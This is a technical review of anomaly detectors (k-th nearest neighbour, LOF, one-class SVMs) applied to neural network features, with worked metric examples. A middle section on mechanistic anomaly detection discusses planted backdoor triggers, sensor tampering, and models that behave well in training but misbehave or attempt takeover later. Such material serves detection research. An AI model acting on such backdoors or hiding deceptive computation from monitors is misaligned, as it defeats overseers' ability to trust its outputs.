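# Nearest-neighbour, one-class and isolation-based anomaly detectors on neural network features

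## Novel inputs, novel computations and detectors on learned features

Anomaly detection finds observations that deviate from some idea of normal: a fraudulent card payment, a cut in a carpet, a dog in a folder of cat pictures. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal definition, in which normal data follow some probability density $p^+$ and an anomaly is any point $x$ with $p^+(x) \le \tau$ for a small threshold $\tau$. Nobody knows $p^+$ for photographs or text, so a detector must use normal examples to estimate where the density is high.

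Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing images. Ruff and colleagues point out that a dog can match a cat of similar fur and colour more closely, pixel by pixel, than two breeds of cat match each other. The internal activations that a trained neural network computes from each input are a better basis, because the later layers of a classifier tend to group images by what they show. The activations at one chosen layer, treated as a vector, are the input's learned features. Most work takes them from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. General-purpose detectors that can score these vectors include distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, one-class support vector machines, Deep SVDD and isolation forests.

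### Scoring a new input

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use a simple form of the common procedure. They start from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cars and dogs. They run the reference set (the examples that count as normal, here all 50,000 training images) through the network and store each image's 512 penultimate activations as a vector scaled to length one. Fitting a nearest-neighbour detector involves little more than keeping these vectors. For a new image, they take the vector from the same layer, and the detector converts it into an anomaly score, which rises as the image looks less like the reference set and raises an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

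Sun and colleagues use only normal data to set the threshold, choosing it so that the detector accepts a high share of normal images, typically 95%. This helps because whoever deploys a detector rarely knows what the anomalies will look like. It is safer to set the threshold on normal examples outside the stored set, because a stored vector is at distance zero from itself. The false alarm rate is also known in advance. At 95% acceptance, 10,000 normal inputs produce about 500 false alarms.

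It is not settled which layer's features work best, although the penultimate layer is the usual choice. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that earlier layers often separated anomalies better than the final features, and they combined scores from all layers using weights fitted on validation samples.

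Their score is the Mahalanobis distance, the standard Gaussian comparison for the other detectors. For a feature vector $z$,

$$d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the reference vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The inverse covariance puts every deviation in units of normal spread. Take two uncorrelated features, one with standard deviation 1 and one with standard deviation 3. A departure of three units adds 9 to $d^2$ along the narrow feature and only 1 along the wide one. Lee and colleagues compute a separate mean for each class and one shared covariance, then take the distance to the closest class.

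The Mahalanobis distance fits the data if each class forms a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. Sun and colleagues tested their features for normality and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the distance can also depend strongly on the length of the feature vector, so that anomalies with short vectors pass as normal. Scaling all vectors to the same length before computing the distance improves detection considerably.

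### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose twenty normal images receive the anomaly scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and four anomalies receive 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal example. There are 80 pairs of one anomaly and one normal image. The anomaly at 12.5 outscores 12 normal images, the one at 18.5 outscores 18, and the other two each outscore all 20. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 70 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%. Random scores would give 50% and a perfect detector 100%, as *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explains.

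FPR95 is the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the normal images. Here the detector must accept 19 of the 20, so the threshold falls between 19 and 20. The anomalies at 12.5 and 18.5 fall below it, so FPR95 is 50%, even though the AUROC is 87.5%.

"False positive rate" is a confusing name for the share of anomalies missed, but it follows from treating normal examples as the positives, as *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and Sun and colleagues do. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, instead treats anomalies as the positives, so its false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. In the example, the threshold has to drop below 12.5 to catch enough of the four anomalies, and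 eight of the twenty normal images (40%) then raise alarms. Lower is better under both conventions, but the two rates are not comparable. AUROC is the same under both.

Neither measure accounts for how rare anomalies are. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs produces about 500 false alarms for each real anomaly, even if the detector has a perfect FPR95 of zero.

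### What kind of difference the benchmarks measure

For a classifier of animal photographs that has a dog class, a photograph of a car is a semantic shift because none of the labels fits. A blurred photograph of a dog, or a drawing of one, is a covariate shift because "dog" is still the right label and only the look has changed. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, and semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$, which also changes $P(X)$.

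An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is, broadly, one from a different distribution than the training data. The benchmarks use the term more narrowly, for semantic shift only. Zhang and colleagues count the car as OOD but not the blurry dog, because the classifier should still answer "dog". Other choices about which inputs deserve an alarm are also reasonable. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as independent. In its example of a vision system at night, every category is familiar, but the operator would still want to know that performance is likely to drop.

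OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. If the animal classifier has no wolf class, a wolf is near-OOD, a handwritten digit is far-OOD, and a car is somewhere in between. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use other photographs of objects as the near group, and digits, textures and scenery as the far group. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes, they found no clean way to separate near from far by meaning, so they sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. The near group on that benchmark is therefore defined partly by how hard its datasets are for those detectors.

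*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that detectors meant for semantic shift mostly respond to covariate shift. They work well on far-OOD images, which look different in every respect, but much less well when the normal test images include blurred or restyled versions of known classes, which they also flag. A high score on a far-OOD benchmark may therefore show little more than that a detector responds to unusual appearance.

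### Novel inputs and novel computations

Everything so far concerns unusual inputs, but a model can also process an ordinary input in an unusual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that labels two images "airplane". It labels the first because of the wings and the sky, and the second because of a small checkerboard pattern that produces the same label whatever else is in the picture.

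The checkerboard has this effect because the network contains a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one simply by adding the trigger to some of the training images and giving those images the desired label. *BadNets* (2017) describes a classifier of US street signs that labels a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a special sticker on it. Backdoored networks like this can perform as well as the best clean ones on the user's training and validation data, so a routine accuracy check does not reveal the backdoor.

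A blurred photograph of an airplane is the opposite case. If the reference set holds only sharp photographs, the input is novel. But if the network still classifies it from the shape of the wings, using the same internal steps as usual, the computation is familiar. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center gave a similar example of a network that has learned an algorithm for addition and uses it to add larger numbers than any in its training.

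Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations.

| | Familiar computation | Novel computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A sharp photograph of an airplane, labelled "airplane" because of its wings | A sharp, ordinary-looking photograph of a truck, labelled "airplane" because of a small planted trigger |
| **Novel input** | A blurred photograph of an airplane, labelled "airplane" because of its wings | A blurred photograph of a truck, labelled "airplane" because of the planted trigger |

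A detector of novel inputs should flag the bottom row, and a detector of novel computations should flag the right-hand column. Both should flag the blurred truck with the trigger and neither should flag the sharp airplane, so only the blurred airplane and the sharp truck with the trigger can distinguish the two detectors. OOD benchmarks don't help much with this, because they score detectors on whether the input is novel. If the animal classifier labels a wolf "dog" because of its muzzle and fur, an OOD detector succeeds by flagging it, though the network may have reached its wrong answer through ordinary computations.

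The sharp truck with the trigger is the hardest combination to produce cleanly, because the checkerboard is itself new, even if it covers only a few pixels. Semantic backdoors come closer to a familiar input because their triggers are ordinary properties of a scene. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) lists green cars, cars with racing stripes, and pairs of objects that act as a trigger only when they appear together. A reference set can contain many cars and many green things, but not green cars that set off the backdoor, because the planted computation would then count as normal. Some novelty in the input is therefore hard to avoid, and "familiar" in the top row is a matter of degree.

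### Outputs that look right for the wrong reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging outputs that arise from a novel computation. *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) describes these as outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons". Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to report what it has internally worked out). He noted that a model may behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and normally on outliers. These two cases separate novel computations from novel inputs. In practice, the task involves a trained network, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour counts as normal, and untrusted inputs with no labels to show which are anomalous.

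Christiano's motivating case is a model that predicts what cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. The model may predict a picture of a safe diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because someone will swap it for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in each case, so inspecting the output cannot distinguish them. The danger grows if people use such predictions to choose between plans. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* argues that where tampering with sensors is easier than doing the job, a search for good-looking results may find plans to tamper. A related worry is a model that behaves well in training only because misbehaviour would not benefit it there, and starts to misbehave once it would. In both cases, the hope is that the model's internal steps differ even when its outputs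 do not.

Jenner and his collaborators acknowledge in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024) that there is no generally accepted formal definition of what counts as a different step, and that finding one may be the largest part of the problem. Filan asked Xu about a model that checks every day whether it is day 50, behaves well until then, and tries to take over on day 50. In one sense, the model runs the same procedure every day. Xu answered that the check always gave the same result during training, so a new result should count as a new mechanism. He conceded that a model trained only before 2024 would then set off an alarm on 1 January 2024. Describing the computation more coarsely would avoid such false alarms but miss the takeover.

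Even a good definition might not lead to a workable test. Christiano's example is the Fermat test for prime numbers, which picks a random $a$ and passes $n$ if $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder on division by $n$. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers such as 561, for different arithmetical reasons, and for many years mathematicians had no efficient test that reliably told them apart. He put the chance at perhaps 20% that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

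Many experiments use backdoors because they need cases where the right answer is known. Researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively of their own accord, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues note, but they can plant a trigger and know exactly which inputs set it off. The substitute is imperfect because a backdoored model is trained directly to misbehave, whereas the model that people worry about would misbehave without such training. The Alignment Research Center also proposes more natural tests, such as whether a detector can tell if a fictional character answers wrongly because the language model does not know the fact or because it represents the character as ignorant of it.

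The talk *Heuristic Arguments* mentions outlier detection on activations as one possible approach, on the intuition that a model's activations should differ systematically between doing a task and deceiving its overseers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists monitoring of this kind among current methods. The scoring procedure measures only how far one vector lies from others. Argument and experiment are needed to show whether that distance tracks the steps that produced an output.

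## Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

The most direct way to measure a vector's distance from a reference set is to take the distance to the set's closest member. That distance depends on one reference vector, which may itself be unusual, so detectors often use the distance to the k-th closest instead. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, trace this score to work published in 2000. Sun and colleagues were the first to study it closely as an OOD detector for classifiers with many classes, though other researchers had already used nearest neighbours to find anomalies when all the normal data belong to one class.

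### The algorithm

The detector scales an input's penultimate feature vector $\phi(x)$ to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\|\phi(x)\|_2$, and computes the Euclidean distance from $z$ to each of the $n$ stored reference vectors. It uses the k-th smallest distance, $r_k(z)$, as the anomaly score and compares it with the threshold.

With only two features, the scaled vectors lie on a circle of radius one, and two vectors separated by an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart. If three reference vectors are at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, a test vector at 60 degrees is 40, 50 and 60 degrees from them, which gives distances of 0.68, 0.85 and 1.00. With $k=2$, its score is 0.85. A test vector at 12 degrees has distances of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.21, so its score is 0.14.

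One way to set the threshold is to score each reference vector against the others. In the example, the vectors at 0 and 20 degrees score 0.35 and the one at 10 degrees scores 0.17. With a threshold of 0.35, the detector accepts the test vector at 12 degrees and flags the one at 60. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to radar images, setting the threshold so that 99% of the reference scores fall below it. On new images made in the same way as the reference set, the false alarm rate was between 1.0% and 1.7%, close to the intended 1%.

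The choice of $k$ depends on the size and variety of the reference set. Sun and colleagues chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, where each class has about 1,000 training images. Averaging the distances to all $k$ neighbours worked about as well as taking only the k-th.

Storing a million ImageNet vectors of 2,048 numbers each takes about 8 gigabytes, and searching them raised the time per image from about 7 to 10 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues found that they could avoid most of this storage and search time by keeping a random 1% of the reference set, which raised FPR95 on ImageNet from 38.5% to 39.2%. They also reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10, so the radius $r_k$ still enclosed the same share of the normal data.

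### The score as a density estimate

By definition, $k$ of the $n$ reference vectors lie within a distance $r_k$ of $z$. That neighbourhood therefore holds a share $k/n$ of the reference data, and dividing the share by the neighbourhood's size gives a density. Unit vectors with $m$ features lie on the surface of a sphere. The surface has $m-1$ dimensions, so a small neighbourhood of radius $r$ has a size of about $c\,r^{m-1}$ for some constant $c$. The estimated density of normal data at $z$ is

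$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{m-1}}.$$

On the circle, $m=2$ and the neighbourhood is an arc that extends about $r$ to each side, so $c$ is 2. The estimate is 2.4 at 12 degrees and 0.39 at 60 degrees. Because $\hat p$ falls whenever $r_k$ rises, a threshold on $r_k$ is also a threshold on estimated density, and anomalies are usually defined by a threshold on density.

The ranking is more useful than the density values. With 512 features, doubling $r_k$ divides the estimate by $2^{511}$, a number with 154 digits. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that the estimate converges to the true density as the reference set grows, with an error that depends on two terms, $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)}$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$. For their CIFAR-10 settings, the first term is $0.001^{1/511}$, or about 0.99, so having a thousand times as many reference vectors as neighbours hardly reduces it. Convergence is faster if the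 features vary in far fewer than 511 directions, as trained features may well do, but the theorem does not establish that.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Sun and colleagues also prove that the detector makes the same decisions as an ideal one, given an assumption about where anomalies fall. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test inputs that are anomalies, and let $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ be the densities of normal and anomalous feature vectors. By Bayes' rule,

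$$P(\text{normal}\mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{in}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{in}(z)+\varepsilon\,p_{out}(z)}.$$

An ideal detector accepts $z$ when this probability is at least some chosen level $\beta$. Nobody knows $p_{out}$ in advance, so Sun and colleagues assume that it equals a constant $c_0$ wherever the normal density is below a cutoff and zero everywhere else. In other words, anomalies are spread evenly over the regions where normal data are sparse. Their theorem states that, with estimated densities in place of the true ones, the ideal rule accepts exactly the inputs for which

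$$r_k(z) \le \left(\frac{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)\,k}{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c\,n\,c_0}\right)^{1/(m-1)}.$$

The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that $p_{out}$ is constant. The probability that an input is normal then depends only on $p_{in}$ and rises with it, so a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on density and therefore on $r_k$. The proof also needs a particular cutoff for where anomalies can occur, which, according to the appendix, "is chosen to satisfy the theorem". The theorem does not cover how accurate the density estimates are.

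The result fails when anomalies are concentrated in a region that normal data also occupy. Suppose 1% of inputs are anomalies and all of them fall in region A, where the normal density is 1 and the anomaly density is 200. Region B has a normal density of 0.5 and no anomalies. An input in A has a 33% chance of being normal, while an input in B is certainly normal, so the best detector flags inputs in A and accepts those in B. But normal data are sparser in B, so $r_k$ is larger there, and any threshold that flags inputs in A also flags those in B.

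### Why scaling matters

Sun and colleagues describe their method as free of distributional assumptions, and $r_k$ indeed does not require the normal data to form Gaussian clouds or any other particular shape. The detector still assumes that Euclidean distance between scaled vectors is a good measure of how much two inputs differ.

Suppose a normal vector has length 20, and its nearest reference vector has length 10 and points in the same direction. Without scaling to unit length, they are 10 apart. An anomaly of length 5, at 60 degrees to the same reference vector, is only $\sqrt{10^2+5^2-2\cdot 10\cdot 5\cdot\cos 60^\circ} \approx 8.7$ away, so it looks more normal than the normal input. After scaling, the normal vector is at distance 0 and the anomaly is at distance 1, so the anomaly is correctly ranked as more anomalous.

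This pattern is common because normal inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than anomalies. On an ImageNet classifier, scaling lowered FPR95 by 61.05 points to an average of 38.5%, so the unscaled detector must have missed more than 99% of anomalies. Random scores would miss 95%, so the unscaled distances ranked many anomalies as more normal than the normal images.

Scaling also has a drawback, because it discards any information in the vector's length. If anomalies typically have short vectors, scaling removes the only sign that a vector pointing in a familiar direction is anomalous. Researchers accept this because direction usually carries more of the meaning. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes this point about DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and measures novelty by the angle between a feature vector and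 the nearest class average.

### The reference set and the layer

A nearest-neighbour detector treats any gap in its reference set as abnormal, even one that makes no difference to the network's task. Rainey and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten types of object in simulated radar images with heavy random noise added, and used noisy images as the reference set. They then tested the same simulated images without the noise. In the four classifiers they examined closely, the detector with $k=1$ flagged between 48% and 92% of these clean images, although the classifiers labelled more than 90% of the flagged images correctly.

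The detector flagged fewer of the real radar images, between 16% and 32%, but the classifiers were less accurate on them. A high score was therefore a poor guide to whether the classifier could still label images correctly. The detector worked as designed, since the reference set contained no clean images and their features lay some distance from those of the noisy ones. Rainey and colleagues did not examine how the classifiers reached their answers, but a network that still gives the right label on a cleaner version of its training data may well be using the same steps as it does on that data.

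Adding more reference vectors may not close such gaps. A million more noisy radar images, for example, would still leave the clean ones uncovered. Conversely, a random 1% sample of ImageNet does about as well as the full set because it still covers every class.

The choice of layer matters because two inputs can be close together at one layer and far apart at another. Sun and colleagues compared the penultimate layer with the projection head, a smaller set of outputs that some training methods add. The penultimate layer was better on every test dataset, perhaps because its 2,048 features preserve more information than the head's 128. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) studied networks that label each part of a street scene. In the convolutional networks they tested, the third of four stages gave better features than the last. Detection in their experiments also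 tended to peak before training had finished, so a layer can become less useful as training continues. Some detectors avoid relying on one layer by tracking an input's neighbours through several.

### Local outlier factor

A single threshold on $r_k$ works poorly when some normal groups are much denser than others. *LOF* (Breunig et al., 2000) gives an example with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a dense cluster and one outlier just outside the dense cluster. The outlier is closer to the dense cluster than the points in the loose cluster are to each other, so any distance threshold low enough to flag the outlier also flags the loose cluster.

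Their solution, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. The calculation starts with a smoothed distance from a point $p$ to a neighbour $o$:

$$\text{reach}(p,o) = \max\{r_k(o),\, d(p,o)\}.$$

Here $d(p,o)$ is the ordinary distance and $r_k(o)$ is the distance from the neighbour $o$ to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The smoothed distance is the larger of the two, which keeps very small distances from making the density estimates erratic. The local density of $p$ is one divided by its average smoothed distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours. LOF is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of $p$. LOF is close to 1 deep inside a cluster, however loose the cluster is, and rises when a point is in a sparser place than its neighbours.

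In a one-dimensional example, the reference points form a dense group at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and a loose group at 10, 11, 12, ..., 20. One test point lies at 1.3, just outside the dense group, and another at 15.5, in the middle of the loose group. With $k=2$, the point at 1.3 has $r_2=0.4$ and the point at 15.5 has $r_2=0.5$, so nearest-neighbour distance wrongly ranks the point at 15.5 as more anomalous. For the point at 1.3, the smoothed distances are 0.3 and 0.4, which gives a local density of 2.9. Its two neighbours each have a local density of 6.7, so its LOF is 2.3. The point at 15.5 and its neighbours all have a local density of 1, so its LOF is 1.

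If all the normal groups are about equally dense, dividing by the neighbours' density changes little, and LOF ranks inputs much as $r_k$ does. The division can also make the scores worse. If a reference set contains several near-identical images, they form a tiny group of very high density, and an ordinary image beside them gets a high LOF. With more than $k$ exact copies, the density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues assume for simplicity that the data contain no duplicates.

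LOF did worse than $r_k$ in Sun and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 40% compared with 11% for $r_k$. Their network was trained to gather each class into a compact group, which may have left few differences in density for LOF to correct. Researchers have also applied LOF to the activations of language models, which are not trained this way.

### Nearest neighbours in high dimensions

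A classic objection to all these methods is that distances become less informative as the number of features grows. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues considered the distance from a random query to a random data point. They proved that if the spread of this distance becomes negligible relative to its average as features are added, the nearest and farthest points end up almost equally far from the query. In their simulations, the nearest and farthest distances could become less distinct with as few as 10 to 15 features.

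Independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1 illustrate the effect. With two features, the distance between two random points averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. With 512 features, it averages about 32, with a standard deviation of about 1. The absolute spread has not shrunk, but it is now small relative to the average. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* (2000) stresses this distinction because readers often take the theorem to mean that the gap between near and far points disappears.

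Beyer and colleagues also identify an exception. When data form separate clusters and the query falls inside one of them, the members of that cluster are clearly closer to the query than all other points. A well-trained classifier produces features of this kind. Sun and colleagues reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 29% with ordinary training to 11% with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together.

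Zimek and colleagues argue that the main problem is features that are irrelevant to the anomaly and add only noise, rather than concentration itself. An outlier that deviates in every feature becomes easier to find as features are added, because each one contributes evidence. In the example with 512 features, the squared distance between two normal points averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of 64. Shifting a point by three standard deviations in 100 features adds 900 to that average, which makes the anomaly easy to detect. The same shift in a single feature adds only 9 and hardly changes $r_k$. Euclidean distance is therefore poorly suited to finding a large change in a few activations.

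High dimensions also produce hubs, reference points that are among the nearest neighbours of many other points. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each of 10,000 random points appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always five, but the counts became more lopsided as they added features. For normally distributed data, the skewness of the counts (zero if they are symmetric) rose from 0.1 with 3 features to 2.1 with 20 and 19.2 with 100. Some points, known as antihubs, were among the nearest neighbours of few or no other points. Across 50 real datasets, the correlation between the number of features and the skewness was 0.62.

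When $k=1$, a few hubs among the reference vectors determine the scores of many inputs, so a corrupted example does more damage if it is a hub. A larger $k$ reduces the dependence on any one vector. Scaling the vectors to the same length may also help, since cosine distance depends only on direction, and Radovanović and colleagues saw no strong hubs when they used it on normally distributed data. They do not expect the same result for most practical data.

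The scores can be hard to interpret even when they rank inputs well. Zimek and colleagues note that distances are not comparable between spaces with different numbers of features, and that a small change in a distance threshold can decide whether a search returns nothing or everything. A threshold chosen for one layer should therefore not be reused for another.

### Scoring parts of an image

A single vector for a whole image can hide a small anomaly. Many image classifiers average the activations at different positions to produce their penultimate features. If there are 64 positions and an unfamiliar object affects only one, the average moves by a sixty-fourth of the change at that position. Patch-level detectors avoid this dilution by storing and scoring a separate vector for each part of the image. They have been very successful at finding defects in manufactured products, whose normal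 examples look much alike.

Galesso and colleagues extended the approach to street scenes, where anomalies include objects such as animals on the road. Their reference set holds 100,000 patch vectors from normal scenes. For each patch of a new image, the detector averages the distances to the three nearest reference vectors, which produces a map of anomaly scores. Adding a score based on the network's outputs improved the results.

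Some of their findings differ from those for whole images. Performance fell when $k$ was larger than 3, whereas Sun and colleagues used 1,000 on ImageNet. Street scenes contain many kinds of patch, and a rare but normal kind may have only a few close matches in the reference set. If $k$ is larger than the number of close matches, the distance is large and the patch looks anomalous. Detection was also still improving at a million reference vectors, although searching that many was too slow to be attractive.

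With a standard convolutional network, nearest-neighbour distance was slightly worse than the output-based score on one of the two main benchmarks and clearly worse on the other, but with a vision transformer it was far better on both. Transformers compute their features in separate groups, called heads. When Galesso and colleagues divided a convolutional network's features into three independent groups, its detection improved. They suggest that grouping reduces the harm from high dimensionality, though they did not find that distances had collapsed to a single value in either type of network.

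Very small anomalies remain difficult to detect because the patches are coarse. The signal from an object much smaller than a patch is diluted by the rest of the patch, just as the signal from a larger object is diluted in an average over the whole image.

### Later versions

Most refinements change the features rather than the score. In an early example, Sun and colleagues limited unusually high activations, which anomalies often have, before computing distances. This lowered FPR95 on ImageNet from 38.5% to 26.5%. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly moves extreme reference vectors towards the centre, where most of the others lie. Otherwise, an extreme vector can be a close neighbour of an anomaly and lower its score. However, some extreme vectors may represent rare but legitimate inputs, and moving them would make those inputs more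 likely to be flagged as anomalies.

*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) deals with networks trained on wrongly labelled examples. It removes the effects of the wrong labels from the learned features, then scores the features with the same scaled k-th distance that Sun and colleagues use.

By 2026, the method was a standard baseline, but some papers defined it differently. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) computes the cosine distance to the k-th neighbour. For unit vectors, this distance is $r_k^2/2$, so it ranks inputs as $r_k$ does and gives the same AUROC. *Catalyst* (2026) defines the score as the average Euclidean distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours and includes no scaling step. Averaging makes little difference, but leaving out the scaling could change the results greatly, as it did on ImageNet. Two papers can therefore correctly report very different results for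 "KNN" on the same network.

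## One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary to the reference data and then needs only the points that determine it, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector keeps the whole reference set and draws no explicit boundary. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues posed the problem in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (1999) as finding a simple region that a new normal point falls outside with a probability chosen in advance. Their longer account, *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001), is the usual reference for the method.

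### The objective and the score

The method relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. Most work on network features uses the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\gamma\,\|z-z'\|^2\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. At a distance of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, the kernel's width, the similarity is down to 37%. A large $\gamma$ therefore means a narrow kernel.

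A kernel of this kind corresponds to a mapping $\Phi$ into a space with many more dimensions, in which $k(z,z')$ is the inner product of $\Phi(z)$ and $\Phi(z')$. The method uses only inner products, so it never has to compute $\Phi$. With the Gaussian kernel, every mapped vector has length one, and the kernel value for two inputs is the cosine of the angle between their mapped vectors. These vectors point in nearly the same direction when the inputs are similar and are almost perpendicular when the inputs are very different. No two mapped vectors are more than 90 degrees apart, so a flat boundary, or hyperplane, can separate the reference set from the origin.

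The one-class SVM looks for the hyperplane that is as far as possible from the origin while most reference points stay beyond it. For $n$ reference vectors $z_i$, it solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\ \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i}\xi_i - \rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Phi(z_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane, whose distance from the origin (the margin) is $\rho/\|w\|$. Each $\xi_i$ measures how far a reference point falls short of the hyperplane, and is zero for points beyond it. The setting $\nu$, between 0 and 1, controls the penalty on these shortfalls.

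The solution has the form $w=\sum_i\alpha_i\Phi(z_i)$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ solve a simpler problem:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(z_i,z_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le\frac{1}{\nu n},\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

The anomaly score of a new vector is then

$$s(z)=\rho-\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(z_i,z).$$

The detector adds up the input's weighted similarities to the reference points and flags the input as anomalous if the total is below the offset $\rho$. Reference points with a positive weight are the support vectors, and the detector can discard the rest.

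### What $\nu$ controls

At the solution, a reference point inside the boundary has a weight of zero, and a point outside it has the largest weight allowed, $1/(\nu n)$. Points exactly on the boundary can have any weight in between. Since the weights add up to one, at most $\nu n$ points can have the largest weight, so the share of reference points outside the boundary is at most $\nu$. It also takes at least $\nu n$ support vectors for the weights to add up to one, so the share of support vectors is at least $\nu$.

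For example, with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and $\nu=0.001$, the largest possible weight is 1/50, so at most 50 images lie outside the boundary and at least 50 are support vectors.

These bounds hold only for the reference set. A boundary that fits the reference points too closely can reject far more than 0.1% of new normal inputs, so it is safer to set the alarm threshold on separate normal examples. AUROC does not depend on the offset $\rho$, because changing it shifts every score by the same amount.

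### The enclosing sphere and the density estimate

Tax and Duin's support vector data description (2004) starts from a different picture, the smallest sphere that encloses most of the mapped reference points. It minimises

$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\Phi(z_i)-c\|^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\quad\xi_i\ge 0,$$

where $c$ is the centre and $R$ the radius. The centre is again a weighted sum, $c=\sum_i\alpha_i\Phi(z_i)$. The weights obey the same limits as before and maximise

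$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(z_i,z_i)-\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(z_i,z_j).$$

For a Gaussian kernel, $k(z_i,z_i)$ is always 1, so the first sum is 1 whatever the weights are. What remains is to minimise the second sum, which is the problem that the one-class SVM solves. The weights are therefore the same, and $c$ equals $w$. The squared distance of a new input from the centre is

$$\|\Phi(z)-c\|^2=1-2\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(z_i,z)+\|c\|^2.$$

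Only the middle term depends on $z$, so the sphere and the hyperplane rank inputs identically. This equivalence can fail when $k(z,z)$ varies between inputs. Deep SVDD also uses a sphere but trains a neural network to map the inputs.

At $\nu=1$, no weight can exceed $1/n$. The $n$ weights must still add up to one, so each of them is exactly $1/n$, and the score becomes

$$s(z)=\rho-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(z_i,z).$$

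Apart from a constant factor, the average on the right is a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump on every reference point and adds the bumps. Schölkopf and colleagues pointed out this equivalence at $\nu=1$ in 1999. Thresholding the score then amounts to thresholding estimated density, as it does for the k-th nearest neighbour. When $\nu<1$, the weights can differ, points well inside the boundary get zero weight, and the sum no longer estimates density.

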